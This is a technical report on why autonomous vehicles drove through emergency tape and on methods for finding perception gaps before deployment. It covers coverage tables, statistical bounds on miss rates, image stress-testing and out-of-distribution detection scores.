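Whether the sensors could have registered the tape is partly a matter of geometry. Assume that the tape is 7.6 cm (3 inches) wide and hangs flat, facing the car, and that the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Then:

height in pixels = focal length × real height ÷ distance

At 40 m the tape is 2,000 × 0.076 ÷ 40 = 3.8 pixels high, and at 21 m it is 7.2.

Assume the lidar's rows of beams are 0.2 degrees apart. At 40 m, neighbouring rows are 40 m × tan(0.2°) = 14 cm apart. The tape is 7.6 cm wide, so a level strip can hang between two rows without either touching it. If the strip's height is random and the beams are very thin, a row hits it about 54% of the time (7.6 ÷ 14). At 21 m, the rows are 7.3 cm apart, so at least one must hit the tape.

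The distance of 21 m matters because it is roughly where a car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) has to react. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s²:

stopping distance = 11.2 × 0.5 + 11.2² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 21 m

On these assumptions, both sensors register the tape before the car has to react. The car takes 1.7 seconds to go from 40 m to 21 m away, and in that time a camera running at ten frames per second records 17 images. The tape's thinness alone is therefore a poor explanation for why a car drives through it at city speed.

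The margin disappears quickly under worse conditions. At 35 mph the same formula gives a stopping distance of 38 m, where the tape is only 4 pixels high and the lidar may miss it. Tape twisted edge-on looks thinner still, and halving the image's resolution before detection also halves the tape's height in pixels. Darkness, rain and glare reduce the tape's contrast. The Cruise and Phoenix incidents both happened after dark, but the reports don't give the cars' speeds as they approached the tape.

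The sandwich boards in San Francisco make the first cause less likely as a full explanation. A board 60 cm wide and 1 m tall would measure 30 by 50 pixels at 40 m, which is ample for a detector. If the boards stood in the cars' view, as the firefighter's complaint implies, the cars drove past objects that their sensors almost certainly registered. However, the public reports do not give the boards' positions.

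The detector may miss the tape even if it covers a few pixels of the raw image. In the two-stage design from the first section, each position in the feature grid covers about 16 pixels in each direction, so at 40 m the tape fills only a quarter of a position's height. Later designs often use finer grids.

Bounding boxes also suit tape badly. A strip across an 8 m street is 400 pixels long at 40 m. If it sags by 30 cm in the middle, the box around it is about 19 pixels high, and the background fills four-fifths of that box. The reference boxes in the two-stage design are at most twice as long as they are wide, so none fits this shape. Sagging helps the lidar, because a strip that drops by 30 cm crosses at least two rows of beams at 40 m, but this produces only a few scattered points, which later software could easily discard as noise.

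### Whether the detector had a label for it

KITTI, Cityscapes, BDD100k and nuScenes, four of the most widely used public driving data sets, have no separate class for tape, so developers who train only on them get no label for it. nuScenes comes closest, with classes for traffic cones and for temporary barriers made of metal, concrete or water-filled plastic. Specialised data sets such as ROADWork label work-zone equipment in more detail.

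Training treats unlabelled objects as background, so adding images of taped-off streets without labelling the tape can make the detector more confident that nothing is there. The developer has to label the tape in both the new images and the older ones.

Cruise and Waymo trained their systems on private data, so the public class lists can't show whether their cars had a label for tape. An investigator with access would look for that class in the label list for the software version the car was running. If the class is there, the investigator would then check whether the detector produced a candidate box for the tape and discarded it for low confidence. That would still be a perception failure, but the developer would fix it with better examples or a different cut-off instead of a new class.

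Some perception systems also report obstacles they cannot classify, usually from lidar points or a map of occupied space. Such a system might have stopped for unlabelled tape, unless it ignored objects that looked too thin or light to matter.

### What a label leaves out

A car that treated every detectable object as a solid obstacle would stop for blown leaves, plastic bags and steam. Developers therefore need some way to mark objects as harmless to drive through. Tape would pass any physical test for this, because it weighs almost nothing, moves in the wind and would not scratch the bumper. The wire on Clay Street shows why it is dangerous to judge harmlessness by thickness. A wire 1 cm thick is far thinner than the tape and only about 1 pixel wide at 21 m, but a live one could have killed somebody.

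Tape closes a road only by convention, and because somebody with authority put it there. People can tell what is closed from how the tape is arranged. Tape that runs across a lane from a pole to the bumper of a police car closes that lane. Tape along the kerb closes the pavement but leaves the road open, and a torn end hanging from a lamp post the next morning no longer closes anything. An object list that contains "tape", "pole" and "police car" does not directly show what is closed. The system also has to work out what the tape is attached to, which side of it is closed and whether the closure still applies.

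According to Waymo, the tape fell while the road was still closed. The officer, the SUV and the crash scene behind them were still there. A human driver would probably have waited or asked. If the software had linked the closure only to the tape, the car would have been free to move when the tape fell, which matches Waymo's account.

A car that stops at every piece of tape can also block the people the tape is meant to protect. San Francisco's firefighters complained as much about cars that stopped as about cars that intruded. Mission Local summarises one report in which a driverless car blocked a fire engine inside its station, and it took more than eight minutes to move the car.

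### When the planner or a person overrules the closure

A planner compares possible paths and penalises each for things like collision risk, broken traffic rules and delay. It may have a correct record of the closure and still select a path through the tape, because stopping would leave the car in the middle of an intersection or in the way of a vehicle behind it. The log should show both options with their penalties.

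A remote worker may also have approved the path. Cedar News reports that Waymo's support staff can look through the car's cameras and suggest a route, but cannot drive the car. Nicholson and colleagues note that when Cruise and Waymo reviewed a sample of incidents with first responders, both companies cited errors by their remote advisers. Their slides do not link those errors to tape. Investigators need every message between the car and its remote staff, because with only the sensor and software logs they could blame the planner for a path that a person suggested.

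The developer can distinguish between the last two causes by replaying the planner on the recorded object list, with a solid barrier in place of the tape. If the car now stops, the planner probably treated the tape as passable. If it still drives through, something took priority over the closure, and the developer can look for it by removing the remote instruction and the vehicle behind, one at a time, until the car stops.

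All four causes remain possible for the San Francisco cars. Narrowing down the cause in Phoenix depends largely on why the Waymo car was standing still. If the log shows that the car was waiting because of the tape, its sensors had registered the tape and the system had treated it as a barrier, at least until it fell. But according to Waymo, the car had stopped for the police SUV before the officer strung any tape, so it could have waited there without ever detecting the tape.

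## Searching for gaps before deployment

A developer can find many gaps before the vehicle reaches a public road. The developer first lists what the vehicle can be expected to encounter inside its operational design domain and counts the training and test examples of each item. The developer needs the list and counts to measure misses for each item and estimate how much the list leaves out.

### Counting what the data contain

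*A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data-driven searches, which look for unusual patterns in recorded driving, from knowledge-driven ones, which start from what experts expect to go wrong. Developers need both to list the edge cases they should test, because they won't find workers in safety vests in recordings from cars that avoided construction zones.

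For workers, the list should cover clothing colour, reflectivity, posture, tools carried, light and weather. For barriers, it should cover the type (cone, board, plastic barrier or tape) and, for tape, whether it hangs across a lane, runs along the kerb or lies on the ground.

Six colours, three levels of reflectivity, four postures, five tools, four kinds of light and four kinds of weather make 5,760 combinations, and most would have no examples in any data set. The developer can start by counting the examples of every pair of attributes, such as yellow with night or crouching with rain, because there are only 279 pairs. Counting pairs will not expose a failure that needs three conditions at once, so the developer should also check the triples that experts consider dangerous.

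In this invented extract from a coverage table, a test encounter is one person or one barrier, however many frames it appears in.

| Cell | Training examples | Test encounters | Misses | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in dark clothes, day | 41,000 | 2,400 | 24 | 1.4% |
| Worker in orange vest, day | 1,900 | 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Worker in yellow vest, day | 85 | 12 | 0 | 22% |
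| Worker in yellow vest, night | 9 | 0 | – | 100% |
| Tape across a lane | 0 | 20 | 6 | 51% |

The detector misses 24 of the 2,711 people in this table, or 0.9%. That rate almost entirely reflects its performance on pedestrians in dark clothes and workers in orange.

Filling in such a table by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use vision-language models, which compare images with written descriptions. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) gave such a model descriptions of a day scene and a night scene, and labelled each image with the better match. On 1,000 day and 100 night images from the BDD100k driving data, the night labels had a precision and recall of 98%. The researchers then checked which labels formed clusters in a detector's internal features, reasoning that these attributes probably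 affect its output. Of the images labelled "night", 81% fell into one cluster, compared with 50% for rain, the next highest attribute.

The method was less accurate for rain and snow than for night. A vest that covers a few dozen pixels is probably even harder, so people should check a sample of the labels in every cell that matters.

Published work often counts examples only by class. In *A Computer Vision Approach for Autonomous Cars to Drive Safe*, Ahammed, Hossain and Obermaisser (2024) built a detector for construction zones from simulated images. They listed the conditions it should handle, including fog, poor daylight and altered lane markings, but their table counts examples only for beacons, cones and barriers. It has between 530 and 1,126 training examples per class and just 10 test examples. Their hazard analysis mentions collisions with construction workers, but the detector has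 no class for workers.

### Measuring misses in each cell

A cell with no misses may still hide a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of detecting n independent workers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 detections out of 12, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22. A detector that misses 22% of workers could still pass that test one time in twenty. Even a perfect result on the 10 test cones used by Ahammed and colleagues would leave an upper bound of 26%.

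To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 encounters without a miss, since ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1. One miss raises the requirement to 473 encounters. For larger samples of n encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is approximately 3 ÷ n.

The formula assumes independent encounters. A camera running at ten frames per second records 299 frames of one worker in half a minute, but those frames share the same vest, posture and light, so together they are much closer to one independent observation than to 299. The test encounters should also come from sites and drives that are not in the training data.

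Requiring 299 encounters in every cell means finding at least 8,970 different workers for the 30 combinations of colour and tool alone. Developers therefore have to decide where a miss would do the most harm and accept looser bounds elsewhere. They should report these as looser bounds, not as passes.

Testing many cells also produces false leads. Suppose the detector misses 5% of people in every one of the 279 cells, and each cell has 20 test encounters. By chance alone, about 21 cells will show three or more misses, an apparent rate of at least 15%. A high miss rate in one cell is therefore a reason to collect fresh examples and retest before spending money on retraining.

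An overall score can hide a detector's weakness at night, as results from Hashemi and colleagues show. They compared a detector trained only on day images with one trained on both day and night images. On real night images, the day-only detector had an average precision of 0.354, compared with 0.411 for the other. On day images, it was slightly ahead, at 0.526 to 0.517. It also scored higher, at 0.467 to 0.462, on the test set with ten day images for every night image, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the detector that was worse at night.

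### Estimating what the list leaves out

Good–Turing estimation, a method from the 1950s associated with I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the hazards in a log to estimate how often the vehicle will meet kinds that the log lacks. It needs only the number of encounters, n, and the number of kinds that occur exactly once, f₁:

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

If a fleet logs 10,000 encounters with hazards and 180 kinds of hazard appear exactly once, about 1.8% of further encounters will be with a kind it has never logged. An encounter picked at random from the log has a 180 in 10,000 chance of being with a kind that appears nowhere else in the log. The next encounter on the road has almost the same chance of being with a kind the log doesn't contain.

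*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that, for any mix of kinds, the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62 ÷ n, where n is the number of encounters. With 10,000 encounters, the typical error is up to 0.8 percentage points, so the true figure could reasonably be 1% or 2.6% instead of 1.8%.

A small share of encounters can account for a large share of the misses. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split overall accuracy into two parts, where B is the share of encounters that fall in thinly covered kinds:

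accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on the rest

Suppose thinly covered kinds of hazard make up 1.8% of encounters (B), and the detector finds half of them and 99% of the rest. It still finds 98.1% of hazards overall, but the thinly covered kinds account for 0.90 of its 1.88 misses per 100 encounters, or nearly half.

How complete a data set looks depends heavily on what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues found 14 activities in recordings of two people wearing motion sensors. Dividing these by sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78 distinct states. With a still finer division, about 95% of expected use fell in states with fewer than five examples. A developer could make nearly any data set look complete or badly incomplete by merging or splitting kinds, so the definitions should be fixed before the count, with separate kinds only where the difference is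 likely to change what the detector does.

The log also has to include hazards that the detector missed, so someone has to review a random sample of the raw video. If the log lists only objects that the detector reported, anything it never reports is absent from both f₁ and n, and the estimate will be too low. An estimate from Phoenix also does not transfer to London, because the formula assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones. The formula gives a stray cone and a crouching worker equal weight. Pal and colleagues address this weakness by weighting each kind by the harm it could cause.

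### Stress-testing on video without labels

According to Ansys Advantage, labelling one hour of driving footage takes about 800 hours of human work, so people cannot review every frame. Hologram, the tool from Koopman's company, reduces that work by comparing the detector's output on altered video with its output on the original. A slightly blurred pedestrian should still be detected, so if the blur sharply changes the detection, the detector was probably already close to failing.

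The invented worker from the earlier calculation shows why this can reveal a weakness with colour. When the worker was close and fully visible, the shape evidence for "person" was 2,000 to 1. Yellow clothing cut the odds to 20 to 1, a confidence of 0.95, which still looked safe. If a slight blur makes the shape evidence ten times weaker, the odds for the worker in yellow fall to 2 to 1 and the confidence to 0.67. The confidence for a worker in a colour that carries no penalty stays above 0.99.

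The software sends the worst of the weakened or vanished detections to a person, who decides whether the object is real. A detection that flickers across neighbouring frames before it settles suggests that the detector struggled when the object first came into view. The vendor claims in Ansys Advantage that the product built on Hologram finds problems 30 times faster than manual analysis, but gives no supporting measurements.

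The software flags disagreements between the detector's results on original and altered frames, so it cannot flag a worker whom the detector misses in every frame. Stress-testing works best on objects that the detector only just finds. For objects the detector never finds, the developer still needs labelled examples or an independent source such as lidar.

This approach is based partly on *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor et al., 2018), a study by eight Carnegie Mellon researchers, including Koopman and his co-founder Wagner. They applied common image degradations to the input of several leading person detectors. They also built more realistic versions of haze and defocus. Because real haze hides distant objects more than near ones, they used pairs of stereo images to work out how far away each part of the scene was.

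Some changes that a person would barely notice sharply reduced performance. In the worst images for one detector, moderate blur or haze lowered the detection score for a person so much that a cut-off low enough to keep the detection would have let through 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false detections per image. In some cases, the simpler alterations, which need no distance information, predicted how a detector would perform on the realistic ones, so a developer with a single camera could still run useful tests.

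Developers still test perception systems by altering images, for example with blur or haze. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) sorted such alterations into 38 categories and tried them on two driving systems in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) present an open toolkit for the same purpose in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, and describe it as a complement to field data. But blur and haze change the whole picture without adding objects to it, so they can show that a detector is weak on a worker in yellow only if such a worker is already in the video.

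### Edited images and generated scenes

Generative models remove that restriction because they can change the worker's clothes in an image. The worker has not moved, so the labels remain valid, and one labelled image can supply a whole row of the coverage table.

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that assign a class to every pixel, using real photographs in which objects had been edited. On one of its two benchmarks, the models' average score was 84.4 out of 100 for the original photographs and 83.2 after the editing software rebuilt them without any edits. New colours lowered the average to 80.5, and new materials, such as wood, metal or stone, lowered it to 60.0.

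Changing colour alone therefore did little harm to performance on average, which is mild evidence against treating every colour change as a likely cause of failure. But the average covers many kinds of object, so one colour could still cause a severe failure on one class. The result for materials is a reason to vary a vest's texture and reflectivity as well as its colour. The unedited rebuild can serve as the control for any such test.

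Edits also go wrong. In one example from *SafeFix* (2025), the software was meant to turn a person's hair red but reddened the background instead. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows a weather edit that changed the cars' positions and colours. If 2% of edits spoil the worker's figure, the test cannot show a miss rate below 1%, no matter how many images it includes. Automatic filters help, but a person should look at every edited image the detector fails on.

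Hashemi and colleagues turned day scenes into synthetic night scenes and found that two detectors scored about the same on them as on real night images. The day-only detector scored 0.372 on the synthetic images and 0.354 on the real ones, while the other scored 0.411 on both. The day-only detector had misleadingly scored higher on the unbalanced test set, but adding the synthetic images put the detector that was better at night ahead.

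To build the converter, however, the researchers needed real night images from the same data set, so the method can only add images to cells that already have some. They also tried a converter built from wildlife camera images, which at night are mostly grey infrared, and the detection results on street scenes barely changed. Part of the drop may therefore have come from lost detail rather than darkness. The researchers suspect that their image generator's limited resolution held back the detection results.

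Developers can also insert new objects into real scenes. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) did this to test detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. All of the detectors missed some objects, including real ones, and whether they missed an object seemed to depend more on its position than on what it was. The researchers found regions of the image where a detector repeatedly missed objects placed on the road. The coverage table should therefore include position in the image as well as colour and light.

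Developers can also generate entire scenes. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes software that produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac. A developer could use the same approach to place emergency tape across a thousand different streets. Simulation also makes it easy to vary several conditions at once. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined an altered stop sign with severe sun glare and found that small changes in the sun's height could strongly affect detection. Before relying on such results, the developer should restage some of the scenes on a track to check that simulated misses correspond to real ones. Tape is hard to simulate because the simulator must reproduce a strip only a few pixels high and a handful of lidar points.

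### Searching fleet logs in plain language

A company's recordings may already contain real examples of a rare case that nobody has found. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at a trade show in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is useful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built a search system called Omnitag to find that fraction.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, describes a more automated search in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). A tool called Meteor starts from a failure and proposes an explanation, such as that the model gives too low a ranking to pale obstacles close to the ground. It then writes descriptions of similar scenes, retrieves matching video, and checks whether the failure recurs. If it does, a second tool, Genario, generates variations for training. For a missed worker in yellow, the query might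 be "person in yellow next to an excavator", and the results would supply real test encounters for a cell that had almost none.

The search can find only scenes that the fleet recorded and the vision-language model can distinguish. If that model also confuses tape with lane markings, the developer will get few results and may conclude that tape is rare. Mobileye's description gives no figures for how many weaknesses Meteor has found or missed. A developer can measure how often the search misses examples by hiding a few hundred hand-labelled ones in the archive and counting how many it returns.

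### Whether the supply of rare cases runs out

Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the road holds enough different surprises, repeatedly driving a vehicle and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe.

His 2018 slides give the numbers. To support a claim of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, Koopman recommends testing for three to ten times that distance, up to a billion miles. (The factor of three matches the bound above, since 300 million miles without a mishap would support the claim with 95% confidence.) He then imagines two worlds in which the vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles:

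- In one, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all.
- In the other, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those improves the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

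Both worlds produce about 1,000 surprises during the test, so we can't distinguish them by counting surprises, but we can with the Good–Turing estimate. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind in the test, so the estimate would be 99%.

Real roads presumably lie in between. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. New kinds of edge cases also keep emerging. Rahmani and colleagues mention the e-scooter, which was an edge case when it first appeared on the streets but later became common.

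Writing for Mobileye in *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) say that adding data and computing power is too slow a way to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. In a companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they note that learning systems can need orders of magnitude more data for marginal gains. Mobileye therefore searches for failures deliberately. It says that Meteor, the system it uses for this, looks for weaknesses that show up repeatedly and ignores "black swan" events, combinations so rare that they will hardly recur.

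Fleet size strengthens the developers' case. Mobileye receives data every day from more than 8 million vehicles. Assuming each drives 10,000 miles a year, they cover 80 billion miles annually. Even in Koopman's second world, a given kind of surprise would have about a 55% chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet within a year. But the vehicle has to record it, upload it and flag it as unusual, and a driver-assistance camera may not capture the data needed for a robotaxi's lidar system.

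Some in the industry reject the idea of collecting cases. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that there are so many rare cases that vehicles are "always encountering new situations". He expects progress from systems that can reason about unfamiliar scenes, as a newly licensed teenager can. If he is right, an unseen kind of hazard may not cause a failure, and a count of unseen kinds would overstate the danger.

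Both sides agree that nobody has to catch every edge case, only enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable, though Koopman thinks that is at least a decade away, if it can be done at all. It is still unclear how fast that risk falls as fleets grow.

To make their case, developers would have to fix a list of hazard types in advance and publish the rate of first-time hazards per million miles as their fleets expand. They would have to count the most harmful types separately and show that the rate falls, including in cities whose data they had not used for training. They would also have to show that weaknesses found in simulation predict failures on the road, because a simulator contains only the hazards that a person or model has generated.

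Koopman would have to show that the rate of first-time hazards stays nearly flat over hundreds of millions of miles, and that vehicles handle these hazards dangerously. If they usually slow down and cope, a heavy tail of surprises could still cause few injuries. Neither side appears to have published these figures, and only the developers have the logs to produce them.

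## Choosing a score that flags unfamiliar input

A monitor needs an OOD score, a number that should become more extreme as the input becomes less familiar, and a threshold at which it raises an alarm. Published scores fall into a few families, based on the classifier's output, its internal features, a model of the images, or the outputs of several networks.

Researchers have mostly designed these scores for new classes, not for new attributes such as yellow clothing. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo, a new class for a system trained on city streets.

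The formulas are easiest to follow for one image crop and a classifier with three classes: person, sign and vehicle. Using a crop assumes that the object already has a box around it. Objects that never get one need other methods.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

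score(x) = the largest p(c) over all classes c

The monitor raises an alarm when this value is low. The classifier has already computed it, so the monitor doesn't have to. The table shows the value for four invented image crops.

| Crop | Raw scores (person, sign, vehicle) | Classifier's answer | Top probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pedestrian | 6, 1, 0 | Person | 0.99 | 6.0 |
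| Distant ordinary pedestrian | 4, 1, 0 | Person | 0.936 | 4.1 |
| Worker in yellow | 1, 5, 2 | Sign | 0.936 | 5.1 |
| Kangaroo | 0, −3, −4 | Person | 0.936 | 0.1 |

The last three crops have the same top probability because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, and in each crop the other two classes score 3 and 4 below the highest. No threshold on the top probability can flag the worker or the kangaroo without also flagging the distant pedestrian, whom the classifier identified correctly.

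A classifier's confidence can help flag unfamiliar input even when that confidence is high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but a real digit still received higher confidence than noise about 90% of the time. Researchers call this probability AUROC. It is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

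Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing the top probability with the energy of the raw scores:

energy(x) = −log Σ exp(z(k)), with the sum running over all classes k

High energy triggers the alarm. The log-sum-exp column in the table shows the same quantity without the minus sign, so a low value in that column triggers the alarm. The log-sum-exp is always slightly above the largest raw score, and it measures how much evidence the classifier found for any class. Softmax discards this information, because the logarithm of the top probability equals the largest raw score plus the energy. For the worker, that is 5 − 5.07 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.936.

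Energy solves the kangaroo problem, because a threshold of 3 on the log-sum-exp flags the kangaroo and passes everything else. Liu and colleagues show a real example in which a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

An energy score does not solve the yellow-vest problem. The worker scores 5.1 and the distant pedestrian 4.1, so any threshold that flags the worker also flags the pedestrian. The worker's score is high because the classifier found strong evidence for a sign, and strong evidence makes an input look familiar under an energy score. Distant pedestrians are common, so a monitor set to catch this worker would raise alarms on most streets.

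Both scores can flag a worker in yellow when the classifier is uncertain. In the first section's example, background was the top class with a share of only 0.54 and "person" had 0.33, so any monitor that examined that candidate box would flag it as suspicious.

### Distance from the training examples

A classifier's last layer of features typically holds several hundred numbers per crop, so it can preserve differences that three raw scores can't. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a crop's features lie from the nearest class, using the Mahalanobis distance:

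M(x) = the smallest value over all classes c of (f(x) − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ(c))

Here f(x) is the list of features, μ(c) is the average of that list over the training examples of class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared distance from the class average divided by the variance, so a deviation of a given size counts for more in a feature that varies little.

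Lee and colleagues use one covariance matrix for all classes, which can hide an unusual colour. Suppose one feature responds to colour. Its variance is 0.25 among people, who mostly wear dull clothes, and 6.25 among vehicles, which come in many colours. A worker in yellow lies 3 units from the average person. With the variance for people alone, the squared distance is 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36, far above the average of 1. If the training data contain equal numbers of people and vehicles, the shared variance is 3.25 and the squared distance is only 9 ÷ 3.25 ≈ 2.8.

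Computing the averages and the matrix takes one pass over the training data, and the score needs little computation afterwards. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. Lee and colleagues tested it on a classifier trained with ten clearly distinct classes, setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. The basic version flagged 54.5% of unfamiliar house-number images, compared with 32.5% for the softmax score. Combining features from several layers and slightly adjusting each image's pixels to move it closer to its nearest class raised this to 96.4%, but the adjustment requires extra passes through the network for every image.

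*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores the classes works about as well. This finding supports the paper's hypothesis that the score does not depend on the classifier's confidence, and is a reason to combine the score with one that does.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption about bell-shaped clouds after finding that the features of their classifier failed a statistical test for it. Their score scales each feature list to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example:

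r(x) = ‖z(x) − z(k)‖, where z(x) = f(x) ÷ ‖f(x)‖ and z(k) is the k-th nearest training example

The scaling matters because distances between an ordinary classifier's unscaled features performed poorly. The vehicle also has to store the training features, which take up about 100 megabytes for 50,000 examples with 512 features each, and about 20 gigabytes for 10 million such examples. Sun and colleagues note that modern search software finds approximate neighbours within milliseconds even in very large collections.

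The choice of k effectively defines how rare is "too rare". Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for their ten-class data. The invented coverage table in the previous section has only 9 workers in yellow vests at night, so the 50th neighbour of another such worker would be a different kind of example, and the distance to it could be large. The table has 85 such workers by day, enough for another to look familiar. The score can separate the two cases only if the features encode both colour and darkness, and 85 examples may still be too few for the detector.

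### Several networks instead of one

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks on the same data, each from a different random start and with the examples in a different order, and average their answers:

p(c) = (1/M) × Σ p(c) from network m, with m running from 1 to M

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends training five networks, each on the whole data set, because training on random resamples, which contain only about 63% of the distinct examples, made results worse.

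A monitor can use the top probability of the average, or it can measure how much the networks disagree:

disagreement = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the individual answers

Entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is highest when all classes are equally likely. If all five networks give "person" and "sign" 50% each, the disagreement is zero because their probabilities are identical. If three give "sign" 99% and two give "person" 99%, the disagreement is 0.62, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes. Distinguishing ambiguity from disagreement is valuable on a road, where many ordinary crops are blurred or half hidden.

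Running five networks takes about five times the computation of running one, which is a serious drawback on a vehicle. The method also fails when the networks share a mistake. If nobody in the training data wears yellow, all five can learn that yellow means "sign". They will then all give the worker a score of about 0.936 for "sign", with no disagreement.

### Models of the images themselves

Another approach leaves the classifier out and learns what the training images look like. A reconstruction model compresses each image and rebuilds it, and the monitor uses the error:

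error(x) = ‖x − rebuilt x‖²

Reconstruction scores rely on the model rebuilding unfamiliar images badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score based on how well a network reconstructed its input, which beat the softmax score on some tasks but not on others. A model that learns general rules about edges and surfaces may rebuild an unfamiliar object very well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an image generator trained on ImageNet's 1,000 everyday classes often accurately rebuilt noisy pictures of textures, despite never having trained on them. A patch of plain yellow cloth is probably easy to rebuild too.

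A density model assigns each image a probability density p(x), and a low log p(x) flags the image as unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such a model can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how many bits it needed to encode each pixel value of an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density. The model needed 3.46 bits per value for new photographs of animals and vehicles, but only 2.39 for house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits on average.

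The researchers traced part of the effect to the lower variance of pixel values in the house-number images. A model trained on house numbers instead did not score the photographs higher than the house numbers.

Later methods fixed this failure. One scores an image by the difference between two log densities, log p(x) − log p₀(x), so that features common to most images cancel out. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.93 for that method on the same pair of data sets. It reports better results for its own approach, which measures how the density changes around an image at several levels of noise. Good results on house numbers don't show that either method would detect a change in somebody's clothes. These models also run alongside the detector, so they add the computation of a second network.

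### Training with example outliers

All the scores so far can use models that have only ever seen familiar data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead show the classifier a large, varied set of unrelated images during training and teach it to be unsure about them:

loss = average of −log p(correct class) over familiar images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p(c) over outliers

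K is the number of classes, and λ sets the weight of the outliers and was 0.5 in the image experiments. With three classes, an outlier with the worker's raw scores of 1, 5 and 2 has a penalty of 2.4. The penalty reaches its minimum of 1.1 when every class receives one third of the probability.

With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, training with outliers reduced false alarms from 34.9% to 9.5% of familiar images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 63.5% to 28.2% for a scene classifier. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at flagging emojis and letters. However, the outliers have to be varied. When the researchers used noisy versions of images as outliers, the network memorised the noise and became no better at flagging anything else.

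Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy, training the classifier to give familiar images low energy and outliers high energy. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, which is the reverse of the measure above. That share fell from 8.5% with the original outlier training to 3.3% with theirs.

Outlier training suits emergency tape better than workers in yellow. Pictures of tape can serve as outliers for a classifier that has no label for it, although a developer with such pictures could also add the label. Using workers in yellow as outliers would teach the classifier to doubt that they are people, so the developer should label them "person" and train on them normally.

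Training with outliers can also reduce accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues found a drop of more than 10% in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way. Such training may therefore make a classifier worse at recognising a person in unusual clothes. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds that the method does not solve cases where normal data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. Both conditions apply to a yellow vest on a city street, because street scenes are very diverse and the vest is a subtle anomaly.

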